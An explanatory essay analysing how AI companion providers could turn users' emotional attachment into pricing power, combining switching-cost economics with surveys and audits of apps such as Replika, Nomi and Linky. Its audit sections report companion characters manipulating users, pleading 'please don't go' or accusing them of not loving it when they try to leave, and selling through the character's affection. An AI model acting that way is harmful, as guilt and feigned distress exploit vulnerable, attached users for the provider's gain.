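# Emotional attachment to AI companions as a source of provider power over price, data and behavior

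## What AI companions sell and what leverage would mean

An AI companion is a chatbot character that a person uses for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The provider, the company that runs the companion, sets its price and controls the model that writes its replies, the memory behind them and whether the character stays available. Some users grow attached to these characters. As with any product people find hard to leave, the question is whether the provider can use that attachment to get users to pay more, share more personal data or behave differently than they otherwise would.

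Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* opens with someone in that position, Sara Megan Kay, who discovered the companion app Replika in 2021 and launched "My Husband, the Replika" the following year. Kay has spent years talking with the husband, Jack, but Luka, the company behind Replika, runs the model and memory that make him recognizable and sets the price. Kay is not naive about this ("We're lonely, not stupid," she told Axios). She is also not wholly confined to one company, since she now uses other AI tools to talk with Jack and make pictures of him. How tightly a bond like hers ties a customer to a provider depends first on what the provider is selling.

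### The product and how it earns money

A companion is built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what should come next. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes three layers that developers add to the model. A persona definition specifies which character the model plays. A memory store keeps facts from earlier conversations and supplies them to later ones, so the character can ask on Thursday about Monday's job interview. The third layer makes the output seem like a person's by adding typing indicators, pauses and an "um" in the voice.

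Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, counted an app as a companion app if it offered a persistent character, allowed free conversation and generated its replies with AI instead of following a script. They tried 30 such apps in December 2025. Sixteen let users create characters and share them publicly, 13 centered on one or a few companions, and the last barely worked. The difference between the first two groups matters for attachment, because a person who samples dozens of characters may relate to them more like a reader of serial fiction than like a spouse.

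Many AI companions are general assistants rather than companion apps. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often slide into emotional reliance on assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, vent about the colleague, get a warm answer and come back. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, found the same pattern in 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, where companionship tended to grow out of practical use. One member of that forum announced an engagement after five months of "dating". Such conversations make up about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, according to platform figures that Shi and colleagues cite, but the platforms are so large that this is still a large number of conversations.

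General-purpose assistants may well account for most AI companionship by now. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these users, 68% had used a general assistant and only 5% a product designed for companionship. So whether a chatbot counts as a companion has to depend on how a person uses it. California's companion chatbot law, as Rijo summarizes it, takes roughly this approach. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, though it exempts products that companies market for efficiency or technical help.

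Most users of companion apps pay nothing. The typical app has a free tier and sells a subscription that unlocks features such as romance, memory or voice. Character.AI, one of the largest services, charges $9.99 a month for its paid tier. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to a figure from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo reports. Providers must earn money from the rest in some other way or serve them at a loss.

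Companion apps make money partly through in-app currency, virtual money that users buy or earn in the app and spend on features or gifts. All five apps in Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues' *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) had one. Some also had levels that track the "relationship" with a character and unlock more intimacy as it advances. Apps also make money from advertising. HiWaifu, one of the five, played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. The trade outlet PPC Land describes a young sub-industry that places ads inside companion conversations, matched to whatever the user is talking about. A provider that relies on advertising can still earn money from a user who never pays, and it earns more the longer that user stays and the more they reveal in conversation.

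### How big the market is

Counts of companion apps have risen steeply, partly because of how the apps were counted. Rauh and colleagues give 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. The last figure comes from the analytics firm Appfigures, which also found that 128 of the 337 had launched in 2025. The other 209 were older, but the 2024 count was only 86, so many must have been added late, perhaps when they began to earn revenue. In October 2025 Brigham and colleagues found 489 distinct apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores. Deepsee.io, which uses a wider definition that includes character chatbots generally, had 4,346 store listings by July 2026, or about 4,040 products after adjusting for the 306 that appear in both stores. Most of these are small. PPC Land reports that on Google Play the top ten apps account for about 44% of all downloads, and 86% of the listings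 have 100,000 downloads or fewer.

Consumers have spent less on companion apps than the download figures might suggest. By July 2025 they had spent $221 million in total across roughly 220 million downloads, or about a dollar per download. Spending in the first half of 2025 was $82 million, up 64% on a year earlier, and the top tenth of apps took 89% of the category's revenue. If that split held for the half-year, the other 300 or so apps shared about $9 million, or about $30,000 each. Spending has grown fast since then, and Rijo puts the romantic and adult segment alone at $162.8 million, across 214 apps, in the first half of 2026. None of these totals measures what attached users pay for general assistants.

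Reported user numbers for Replika vary widely. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite more than 30 million registered users in August 2024, while *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) gives 2.5 million users. Registering takes little effort, so a better measure is monthly active users, the people or accounts that used the service at least once in a month. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly active users when Pennsylvania sued it in May 2026. But this measure counts someone who opened the app once the same as someone who talks to the same character every night.

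### Attachment, and how many people have it

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a user seek closeness to a particular companion and feel distress at losing it. The idea comes from attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. De Freitas finds all four of the theory's usual markers among companion users: they keep the companion close, feel distress at its loss or long absence, turn to it for comfort (a "safe haven"), and gain from it the confidence to get on with other things (a "secure base"). De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the last marker is the most tentative. Closeness and distress matter most for a provider's power because they make leaving painful.

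Attachment differs from liking a product. In one survey that De Freitas describes, active Replika users predicted how they would feel if they lost their companion, or a favorite app, brand, car, voice assistant or game character. They expected about as much disappointment in each case, but they expected to mourn the companion more than any of the other technologies, and less only than a pet. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were all active Replika users, so the result is weak evidence about companion users in general, but it does distinguish mourning from disappointment. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues tracked how much participants liked an AI model and, as a sign of "wanting" it, how sad they felt when conversations ended. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants, while for 23% wanting rose and liking fell.

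Heavy use doesn't prove attachment either. A programmer can use an assistant all day and still readily switch when a better one comes out. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes a respondent who would make such a switch "with zero emotional response". Nearly half of the AI users in that survey regularly used two or more chatbots, so they already had an alternative.

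Estimates of how common attachment is depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) asked Americans what they use chatbots for, while Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* asked about attachment directly.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
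| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Verasight | US adults, November 2025 | Have ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Use AI for at least one of seven social or personal purposes, including entertainment | 27% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | The 27% above | Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% |
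| Imagining the Digital Future Center | The 27% above | Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | The 27% above | Would not miss it at all | 36% |

These figures are closer than they seem. Thirty-six percent of 27% is about 10% of online adults, and the group that would miss AI a lot comes to about 6%, close to Verasight's result. A US-UK survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, reported by Axios, also suggests that far more people try chatbots for companionship than bond with them. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots this way, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 reported a bond, and that was the highest share of any age group. Still, 6% of American adults is roughly 16 million people. These surveys don't establish how many of the people who are attached also pay.

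### What a provider could gain, and how to tell

The obvious gain is money, since a provider might charge an attached user more, sell her upgrades and gifts, or keep her subscribed for longer. Providers also gain data, though less visibly. In the Elon survey, 39% of those who use AI socially had told it things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private. Some apps reward users for personal information. Brigham and colleagues found that Linky, a character app, paid users in its own currency for uploading photos and supplying their height, weight and occupation. Behavior covers whatever else the user does because of the companion, such as staying another half hour, buying a product or changing an opinion. Because time and data can bring in advertising revenue, a provider may profit from a user's attachment without raising prices.

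A provider can use a user's attachment through two kinds of control, which call for different evidence. It can change the companion by rewriting its personality, cutting its memory, moving romance behind a paywall or shutting it down. The user then faces new terms, and her reaction shows how much she will accept. The provider can also leave the terms alone and steer the user through what the character writes to her. A video service can offer a discount on its cancellation page, but it has no beloved character that can appear hurt when the customer says goodbye. De Freitas argues that such displays of distress appeal to people's urge to give care as well as their need for comfort, so that leaving means both losing a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. Many such messages would count as dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the provider at the user's expense by distorting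 choices or information. Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition that does not require the designer to have intended this effect.

Ordinary subscription businesses also have some power over their customers. People forget to cancel, and a music service holds years of playlists. Economists use the term switching cost for what a user loses by moving to a rival. With a companion, that includes the shared history and the work of rebuilding the character elsewhere. The exit cost is the harm to a user of leaving altogether, including grief. Both allow hold-up, in which one side worsens the terms after the other has made an investment that is worth little anywhere else. Kay's years with Jack are such an investment, although her use of other tools suggests that some of their value would carry over to another service.

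Leverage is a provider's ability to get money, data or behavior that a user without the bond would not give on the same terms. Suppose two people find a companion equally useful, whether for company on slow evenings or for practicing difficult conversations, but only one is attached to it. The provider then doubles the price. If both stay, the product's usefulness is enough to explain why, and the increase doesn't show leverage. If the unattached user leaves and the attached one pays, the bond has let the provider charge more. The same comparison applies when the provider asks for more personal data or sends a message urging users not to log off. A user who gladly pays $9.99 a month for a companion she loves is not, on her own, evidence of leverage, because she might pay the same for an equally useful product without the bond.

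A fair objection to this test is that the bond is part of what the user values and cannot be subtracted. People pay for surgery on an old dog, and nobody concludes that the vet has power over them. The objection seems right for the price a user accepts at the start. It is weaker once the bond has formed and the terms get worse, because the user may then be paying more to avoid a loss than to get a benefit. Those two motives could diverge in people like the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the AI more while liking it less, though nobody in that trial was charged for it.

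Few real cases allow such a clean comparison. No provider is known to have published its churn, the rate at which users or subscribers leave, separately for attached and unattached customers. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the design of the apps, experiments, users' reactions when a companion changes, and company accounts. If an app repeatedly tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, its provider is trying to use the bond, but only users' responses can show whether the attempt works. Heavy use that brings in little revenue would be evidence against leverage over money, but would leave open whether the provider has leverage over data and behavior.

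## How a bond could turn into pricing power

Economists have a detailed theory of how firms treat customers who find it hard to leave. They developed it for products such as bank accounts, photocopiers and airline tickets, but much of it also applies to AI companions. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey this work in *Coordination and Lock-In* and count psychological switching costs alongside the cost of replacing equipment and the effort of learning to use a new product. They note that social psychologists have shown that people come to prefer products they have already chosen or received. Attachment to a companion would be a much stronger form of this preference.

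### Low prices first, higher prices later

The simplest model in this literature has two firms, one customer and two periods, and neither firm can commit in advance to its second-period price. Suppose serving the customer costs either firm $10 a period and switching firms would cost her $5. In the second period, the rival can't profitably charge less than $10, so her current firm can charge just under $15 and keep her. Both firms foresee this extra $5, so in the first period they compete for her by bidding the price down to $5. In general, if c is the cost of serving her and s is her switching cost, she pays c − s at first and c + s afterward.

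Her total bill is $20, the same as if switching were free. So a high price for an existing customer doesn't prove that she has lost out overall, because an earlier discount may have made up the difference. Firms that foresee the increase have reason to offer that discount even if she doesn't foresee it. This matters for companions because few people start using a chatbot expecting to fall in love with it.

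Real firms usually have old and new customers at the same time. Klemperer's *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995) describes their choice between a low price that wins market share and a high price that "harvests" profit from locked-in customers. A firm that expects a long future has reason to keep its price low, while one that needs cash now has reason to harvest. Chevalier and Scharfstein, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, found that in recessions the supermarket chains under the most financial strain raised their prices relative to the others. By the same logic, a companion startup that is running out of money would be more likely to raise prices for its attached users than one that expects years of growth.

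### Hold-up when the investment is a relationship

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with a printing press. A press owner installs a machine for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the machine. Once it is installed, the best offer from anyone else nearby is $3,500. The publisher can then claim hard times and cut the rate almost to $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner will accept because the alternative is no better. Without a second publisher nearby, the owner could only move the machine elsewhere, where it would be worth $1,000 a day after running costs, so the original publisher could take up to $3,000 a day.

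A companion user who has put in months of conversation is in the same position as the press owner. A rival app protects her, as the second publisher protects the press owner, but only to the extent that she would accept its companion instead. The economist Oliver Williamson called the change that creates this position a "fundamental transformation". Many sellers may compete for a customer at the start, but the winner then has an advantage over the rest because it controls assets specific to the relationship.

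Klein and colleagues themselves apply the argument to friendship. Members of a country club make it valuable by becoming friends. An outside owner could then raise their fees, up to what it would cost them to move as a group, or threaten to admit people they dislike. They argue that this is why members usually own social clubs jointly, while golf courses where people only play golf often have private owners. Companion users are more exposed than club members, who can leave together and keep their friends. A user who leaves can take her memories and perhaps a chat log, but the provider keeps the model that produces the character.

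Providers can also exploit a bond without raising the price. Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms can instead lower quality for locked-in customers, and that a promise about price does little to protect those customers if a contract can't specify quality. A companion's warmth or sense of humor would be hard to specify in a contract. A provider could keep its subscription at $10 for years while moving users to a model that is cheaper to run.

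### A worked example

Suppose a user values her companion's service at $20 a month, apart from the bond. A rival offers an equally good service for $10. She would pay $60 to avoid the grief of losing her companion, or $5 a month over a year.

First, assume that she would accept the rival's companion as a substitute. If she switched, she would get $20 worth of service a month for $10, less $5 for the grief. That would leave her $5 a month better off than if she had no companion and no grief. If she stays, she gets $20 a month minus her provider's price. She therefore stays at any price up to $15, and the $60 acts as a switching cost.

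If no rival can replace this character, the other app is worth nothing to her. Leaving then means having no companion and grieving, a loss of $5 a month, so staying is no worse as long as the price is $25 or less. At $25 she pays $5 more than the service is worth to her, only to avoid the grief, so in this case the $60 is an exit cost. She would be better off if she had never met the companion, but she has no reason to quit now.

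With the same numbers, quality could fall while the price stayed at $10. The service could drop in value from $20 to $15 before she moved to an acceptable rival, or to $5 if no rival would do.

These ceilings depend heavily on how far ahead she looks, because she would grieve once but pay for the subscription every month. Spread over three months, $60 is $20 a month, but over five years it is only $1 a month. A user who thinks each month about how much it would hurt to leave now will tolerate a much higher price than one who adds up years of payments.

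There is little evidence for a realistic alternative to the $60 figure. The closest comes from marketing research on brand loyalty. In a study of breakfast cereal purchases that Farrell and Klemperer describe, Shum (1999) estimated that households behaved as if switching brands cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any brand. Cereal makers evidently could not turn all of that loyalty into a premium, since even their full prices were lower than that. Shum also found that advertising could win over a rival's loyal buyers. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, a marketing study using data on packaged goods, treats this kind of inertia as a psychological switching cost and disputes the conventional view that it weakens competition.

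These studies measure habit in buying products such as cereal. The Replika users in De Freitas's survey expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of a favorite brand, so the switching cost per person may well be larger for AI companions. But a large switching cost doesn't necessarily produce a large premium if the seller has to charge everyone the same price.

### Why the provider has to tell users apart

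Suppose the provider has 100 users. Five are attached enough to pay $25, and the other 95 will leave if the price goes above $10.

| Pricing | Unattached users | Attached users | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $10 | 95 pay $10 | 5 pay $10 | $1,000 |
| One price of $25 | 95 leave | 5 pay $25 | $125 |
| Separate prices of $10 and $25 | 95 pay $10 | 5 pay $25 | $1,075 |

Charging everyone $25 would bring in more revenue than charging everyone $10 only if more than 40 of the 100 users were attached. With five attached, the provider would gain only by charging those five more than the rest, and the gain would be $75, or 7.5% of revenue. That could still matter a lot to a company with thin margins. If each user costs $8 a month to serve, the extra $75 raises monthly profit from $200 to $275.

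Separating the groups with subscription tiers, the obvious method, works less well than the table implies. If the $10 tier includes an attached user's companion unchanged, she will choose that tier, so the provider has to leave out something that matters to the bond, such as long-term memory. The cheap tier then competes with the expensive one, much as a $10 rival would. If she would accept a companion without long-term memory, she will pay at most $15 for the full version, and total revenue is $1,025. To charge her $25, the provider needs a cheap tier that is useless to her but still worth $10 to everyone else.

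Gifts and other extras avoid this problem. Farrell and Klemperer observe that low prices are most clearly followed by high ones when locked-in customers buy separate follow-on products, such as spare parts and repairs. The seller then doesn't need to work out who is locked in. A virtual necklace for a companion is such a product. Its price doesn't drive away unattached users, because they won't buy it. An attached user can buy one every week.

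A provider could also tailor its offers to each user. Most subscription businesses have to guess how much a customer would hate to leave, but a companion provider may have a conversation where the customer says so. It could then offer a discount to users who seem ready to leave while charging full price to those who seem devoted. The theory doesn't show that any provider does this.

The example understates the provider's opportunity in one respect, because it assumes that all 100 users pay, while most users of companion apps pay nothing. Raising the subscription price loses no revenue from free users, so the effect on revenue depends on the share of subscribers who are attached. That share could be above 40% even if attachment is rare among all users. Providers also would not need to know exactly the most each person would pay. If a provider raised the price for five attached subscribers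 from $10 to $25 and three quit, its revenue from the group would stay the same.

### What holds providers back

In theory, the strongest limit is competition for new users. In one of Farrell and Klemperer's models, new firms can enter freely and some customers drop out each period. The numbers from the example can be put into this model, with a cost of $10 a month, a switching cost of $60 and a 1-in-12 chance each month that a user leaves for good, which makes the average stay a year. The established provider then charges $15 a month. Firms competing for a new user price her first month at $55 below cost, which means paying her $45 to join. That discount equals the $5 premium she can expect to pay in each of the 11 months that follow, so on average she pays $10 a month, the same as if she had never become attached.

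Companion apps don't usually pay people $45 to sign up. One reason, according to Farrell and Klemperer, may be that very low introductory prices attract people who take the offer and never buy anything. A free first month gives the user back only $10 of the $55. If the provider spends the other $45 on advertising, the user is worse off even though the provider makes no extra profit.

A free tier also gives everyone the early bargain, but only users who become attached pay for it later. Competition could therefore leave the average user no worse off and still let providers charge attached users more than the service is worth to them. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them, though the effect depends heavily on how customers form expectations.

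Using several apps weakens a provider's hold more directly. Business customers sometimes take on the cost of a second supplier just to make the first one compete, and a companion user who has built the same character on two services has done something similar. Sara Megan Kay, who now talks with Jack through other tools as well as Replika, may have done this unintentionally. If a good copy elsewhere reduced the loss in the example from $60 to $12, the provider could charge at most $1 a month more than a $10 rival.

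Rivals can help users by offering discounts to those who switch, but not everyone will benefit equally. In a model by Chen (1997) that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, firms win over each other's customers who have low switching costs and charge higher prices to those who stay. If the companion market worked like this, competition would help mildly attached users more than strongly attached ones.

Klein and colleagues' main remedy for hold-up is for whoever depends on an asset to own it. For a companion, this means running an openly available model on one's own computer, where no company can raise the price or rewrite the character. Two of the 20 long-term companion users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) had turned to local models because they worried about privacy. Running a local model takes technical skill, and it does little for someone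 already attached to a character on a company's private model unless the bond survives the move.

Reputation can protect people who don't have that skill. In Klein and colleagues' account, a firm keeps an informal promise as long as breaking it would lose more in future business than it would gain immediately. Companion users have active forums where they could warn each other about a provider that took advantage of them. But this protection fails when the provider has little future business to lose. A company that is about to close an app could profit from one last price increase even if every user hated it.

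Finally, users can quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a product that gets worse, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more inclined to complain, so an attached user may write a long, anguished post where an indifferent one would cancel. But a company has less reason to act on a complaint when it believes the customer will stay anyway. It might even learn from the complaint which users are the most attached.

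Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed had found complaining useless. One said an app's lead developer told users who reported problems that they must have prompted the behavior themselves. The same person said the company deleted negative posts. Another left the companion app Nomi.AI because its developers had become confrontational with users who raised legitimate issues. A third said they would take the loss of a companion "pretty bitterly" but would then look for another platform. The interviews show that some attached users leave or expect to, but not how many, because Eom and colleagues recruited in Reddit communities for companion users, where people who have given up on companions are unlikely to be.

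Someone with a $60 exit cost may not pay up to that limit. A user on a tight budget may have to leave at $15, however much it hurts. A price increase might also damage the bond it relies on, if the user starts to see the character as a sales device. The simple models leave this out because a product like a bank loan keeps its value even if the borrower feels betrayed.

### Critical accounts of commodified intimacy

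In *Cruel companionship*, the media scholars Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps can become, for some users, what the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant called "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a better life but stands in the way of it. The apps promise relief from loneliness, but the companies that run them have a financial reason to keep users dependent. They call this conflict the "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

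Most switching-cost models take a cost like the $60 as given. Muldoon and Parke's main addition to the economics is the view that companies deliberately produce the attachment behind it. They describe "emotional upselling loops", in which an app deepens a user's attachment and then sells her more intimacy. For example, some users received voice messages that they had to pay to unlock, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". If design choices like this raised the loss in the example from $60 to $120, the most the provider could charge an attached user would rise from $25 to $30.

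The economists Farrell and Klemperer discuss firms that deliberately create switching costs through loyalty programs or incompatible technology. A companion app that cultivates attachment also creates a switching cost, but it does so by making it painful to leave rather than by rewarding customers for staying, as an airline's loyalty program does.

Muldoon and Parke also argue that companions can displace human relationships, because a user who relies on an undemanding character may stop practicing the skills that friendship requires. That would change the $20 in the example as well as the $60. As her friends drift away, company in the evening becomes worth more to her, and the provider can charge more for a product that is no better. The basic pricing models miss this because they treat the service's value to her as fixed. Muldoon and Parke say that these dynamics don't affect every user,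 however, and their article is mainly theoretical. It gives reasons why a provider might profit from dependence but doesn't measure how often one does.

Muldoon and Parke's claim that users become more valuable as they become more dependent also needs a qualification. On a flat subscription, someone who talks to a companion for three hours a day pays the same as someone who talks for ten minutes, and she costs more to serve. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn only about 3 cents per hour of use from subscriptions. Ark thought that advertising like that on social media could raise this fivefold. At those rates, a user who spends two hours a day on an app would bring in about $1.80 a month from subscriptions, or $9 with advertising. A provider could then earn more from an attached user's time than from charging her a higher subscription.

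Eom and colleagues argue that the real product of companion platforms is continuity, since users have to keep paying to keep the relationship. This closely matches the case in which a user pays $25 for a service worth $20. They also distinguish dedicated companion apps from general assistants. A company that sells the bond has a reason to preserve it, but a company that sells a general assistant may break a bond for unrelated reasons, such as saving on infrastructure.

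The power to hurt attached users is different from the ability to profit from them. A company that retires an old model to save money may cause each attached user $60 worth of grief, but it isn't asking them for anything, so this is not hold-up. Eom and colleagues' title calls such harm an externality, the economist's term for harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The company has no financial reason to take that grief into account unless it expects to lose business or reputation over it.

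## What audits of companion apps find

If the economic theory is right, a provider that wants to profit from attachment should sell extras that only attached users will buy and keep something the bond depends on out of its free tier. Researchers have systematically audited companion apps for these practices, using the apps as a customer would and classifying what they see.

Rauh and colleagues audited the free and subscription versions of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. Brigham and colleagues tried their 30 apps a month later without buying anything, so their audit covers more of the market but excludes paid features.

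### How the audit worked

Rauh and colleagues started from a list of more than 130 apps, narrowed it to those that simulate relationships and let users customize their characters, and chose the five with the most users. The five are quite different. Replika gives each user a single companion, who appears in a furnished room the user can redecorate. Nomi also centers on one relationship. On Linky and HiWaifu, users browse a marketplace of characters other people made, and Linky also has slot machines. Paradot is somewhere between these two types.

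One researcher tested the apps on factory-reset phones, following a three-stage script. The researcher first opened an account and created a character, then tried what a user can do without paying, such as sending a few messages and clicking through the settings and shops. In the third stage, the researcher bought a little in-app currency, subscribed, tried the features the subscription unlocked and followed the steps for canceling. The team also checked what notifications each app sent after 4 hours and 25 hours without use.

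Two team members then independently marked every dark pattern they saw in the recordings of the second and third stages. Each pair compared notes but didn't have to agree, because the aim was to miss as little as possible.

An audit of new accounts captures only early use. The researchers had no bond with the characters and no months of shared history to lose. By the logic of hold-up, a provider gains most from worsening the terms after the user has invested in the relationship, and the audit can't observe that period.

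The apps also keep changing. Luka now advertises *Replika*'s "biggest update since 2017" in the Canadian App Store, saying the companion checks in unprompted and encourages users to contact friends or take a walk. If the update does what Luka promises, that encouragement would work against dependence.

### What the annotators counted

The team sorted the dark patterns into two established types and a third group for anything that fit neither.

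| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Information flow means what an app tells users and when. In 54 of the 87 cases, the problem was missing or unclear information. HiWaifu, for example, listed features as free but mentioned in the small print that users had to pay after reaching a limit. Other cases involved exaggerated claims, such as that a character had "infinite" memory.

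Choice architecture means which options users have and how the app presents them. In just over half of these cases, the app made one option more prominent than another, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining. Default settings could also cost users money, for instance by selecting a paid chat model when free ones were available.

The remaining 89 patterns included pop-up ads, often timed to appear just before a screen the user wanted to see. Annotators were unsure whether some of these were dark patterns or merely marketing.

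Rauh and colleagues count patterns that depend on a relationship with the character together with patterns that would work just as well in a weather app, such as a large subscribe button. Their total of 276 therefore doesn't measure how far the apps exploit attachment. It also doesn't show that Replika is more manipulative than Nomi, since an app with more screens gives annotators more to find.

The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 patterns, often over whether a common sales technique had gone far enough to count as manipulation. Only 4 of these disagreements concerned information flow, while 11 concerned the "other" group. The disputed designs included features locked by level, currency given for inviting friends and a character's thanks for a purchase. The annotators thus agreed more easily about hidden prices than about some of the designs most specific to companions.

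### Designs that connect the bond to payment

Paradot displayed a notice that the character was creating memories, but when the user clicked through to see them, the app showed a pitch for an upgrade instead. If the memories come from the user's own conversations, she must pay to see material she supplied. This is closer to a teaser than a ransom, though, because she hasn't lost anything she had before.

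Replika, Linky and Paradot had relationship levels that unlocked more intimacy. Paradot users reached new levels by earning "relationship points". Twelve of the 30 apps in Brigham and colleagues' sample had levels of some kind, including seven of the ten with the most reviews. Some of these levels tracked the user's progress in the app rather than closeness to a character.

A relationship level discourages users from switching to another app, much as loyalty programs discourage travelers from switching airlines. It also turns closeness into a score that users can raise by doing what the provider rewards.

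Replika's in-app currencies connect its levels, subscriptions and store. According to the app's help pages, users earn coins each time they level up and receive rewards for opening the app each day. On the seventh day they get a secret gift, and the count starts again. Subscribers get extra gems, a second currency. Any user can also buy gems with money, then spend them in the store or convert them into coins. Both currencies buy clothes for the companion or furniture for its room.

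Rauh and colleagues point out that in-app currencies make it harder to keep track of real spending and often leave the user with a small balance that is worth nothing outside the app. That balance is a minor switching cost, but any mobile game could create one like it.

Six of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried gave users in-app currency for watching ads, and three gave it for time spent in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart gave one gem for every five minutes. An attached user who can't afford gifts for her companion could earn them this way, and the provider would get more ad views or longer use from someone who never subscribes. The character app PolyBuzz heavily discounted its currency for users who linked a credit card, which would make later purchases easier.

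Some apps use the companion to sell subscriptions and other purchases. Replika showed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and the character responded happily when the user bought something for it. EVA AI Girlfriend, an app in Brigham and colleagues' sample, went further and presented ads for its premium subscription as if they came from the companion.

The character's thank-you message for a gift is harder to judge. Shop assistants also thank customers, and a character that ignored a gift would seem broken. But a user who cares about the character may buy another gift to get the same reaction, and the provider can sell as many gifts as the user wants to give.

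Near the end of the audit, the researcher told each character that the user would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked why the user was canceling "our chats". HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

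These were single replies, so they can't show how often an app responds this way. De Freitas and colleagues have tested replies to goodbyes on a much larger scale. It's also hard to know whether anyone at the companies planned these single replies. A language model trained on human conversation may well write a hurt reply to a breakup without being told to. Of the 171 cases in which Rauh and colleagues found an app presenting a character as humanlike, 84 were in model-generated text or images and 67 were in the interface. They couldn't tell which of the two the other 20 belonged to.

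The interface is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because somebody presumably wrote or approved its wording. When Brigham and colleagues began deleting their Replika account, the app showed the companion with crossed arms and the words "Is this the end?" In two other apps in their sample, the companion pleaded with the user on the exit screen not to leave. One was Cute AI, whose buttons offered a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*. These screens don't show whether anyone stayed or paid because of them.

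An audit of new accounts may miss sales opportunities that arise in longer relationships. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws partly on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI. Some said their companion had accused them of not really loving it. One said that during arguments "the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", after which the user has to pay.

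Hiniker and colleagues define relationship-based deceptive patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) uses the same definition. The argument example fits this definition well if the company wants the quarrels. If they are a side effect of the model generating dramatic dialogue, the provider still profits from them if it charges by the message.

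### What paying unlocks

The free version of Replika lacks several features that matter to a romantic bond. Replika's help page for its Pro subscription lists the option to set the relationship status to "Romantic Partner" as the first feature. Replika says its more expensive Ultra plan includes everything in Pro and adds "elevated emotional intelligence", daily reflections on the user's chats and the ability to save memories.

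The table combines these pages with what the two audits recorded. The US prices come from App Pricing Lab's *Current In-App Purchases* (2026), a tracker of App Store prices. Apple's listings don't label the Pro plans, but plans listed without another plan's name are presumably Pro.

| App or plan | What paying unlocks | How users pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika Pro | Romance, voice messages and background calls, unblurred messages and photos | $7.99 or $14.99 a month, $49.99 or $69.99 a year | US prices on March 30, 2026 |
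| Replika Ultra | Everything in Pro, plus saved memories and more "emotionally aware" replies | C$114.99 a year | Undated Canadian listing |
| Paradot | A look at the character's "memories" | Paid upgrade | November 2025 |
| Nomi | More than one companion | Subscription | November 2025 |
| Linky | Random draws of character cards | In-app currency | November 2025 |
| Kindroid | Posting on a social feed as the companion | Subscription | December 2025 |

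Many apps also charge for conversation itself. In Brigham and colleagues' sample, 19 of the 30 apps sold some form of enhanced chat, such as unlimited messages, and five of these offered explicitly sexual chat. Seven apps let users dress their companions but charged money or in-app currency for most or all of the clothes.

Replika's plans are structured roughly as the theory predicts. Someone who wants a friendly chat can use the free version, someone in love with their companion has a reason to buy Pro, and someone who worries that the companion will forget them has a reason to buy Ultra.

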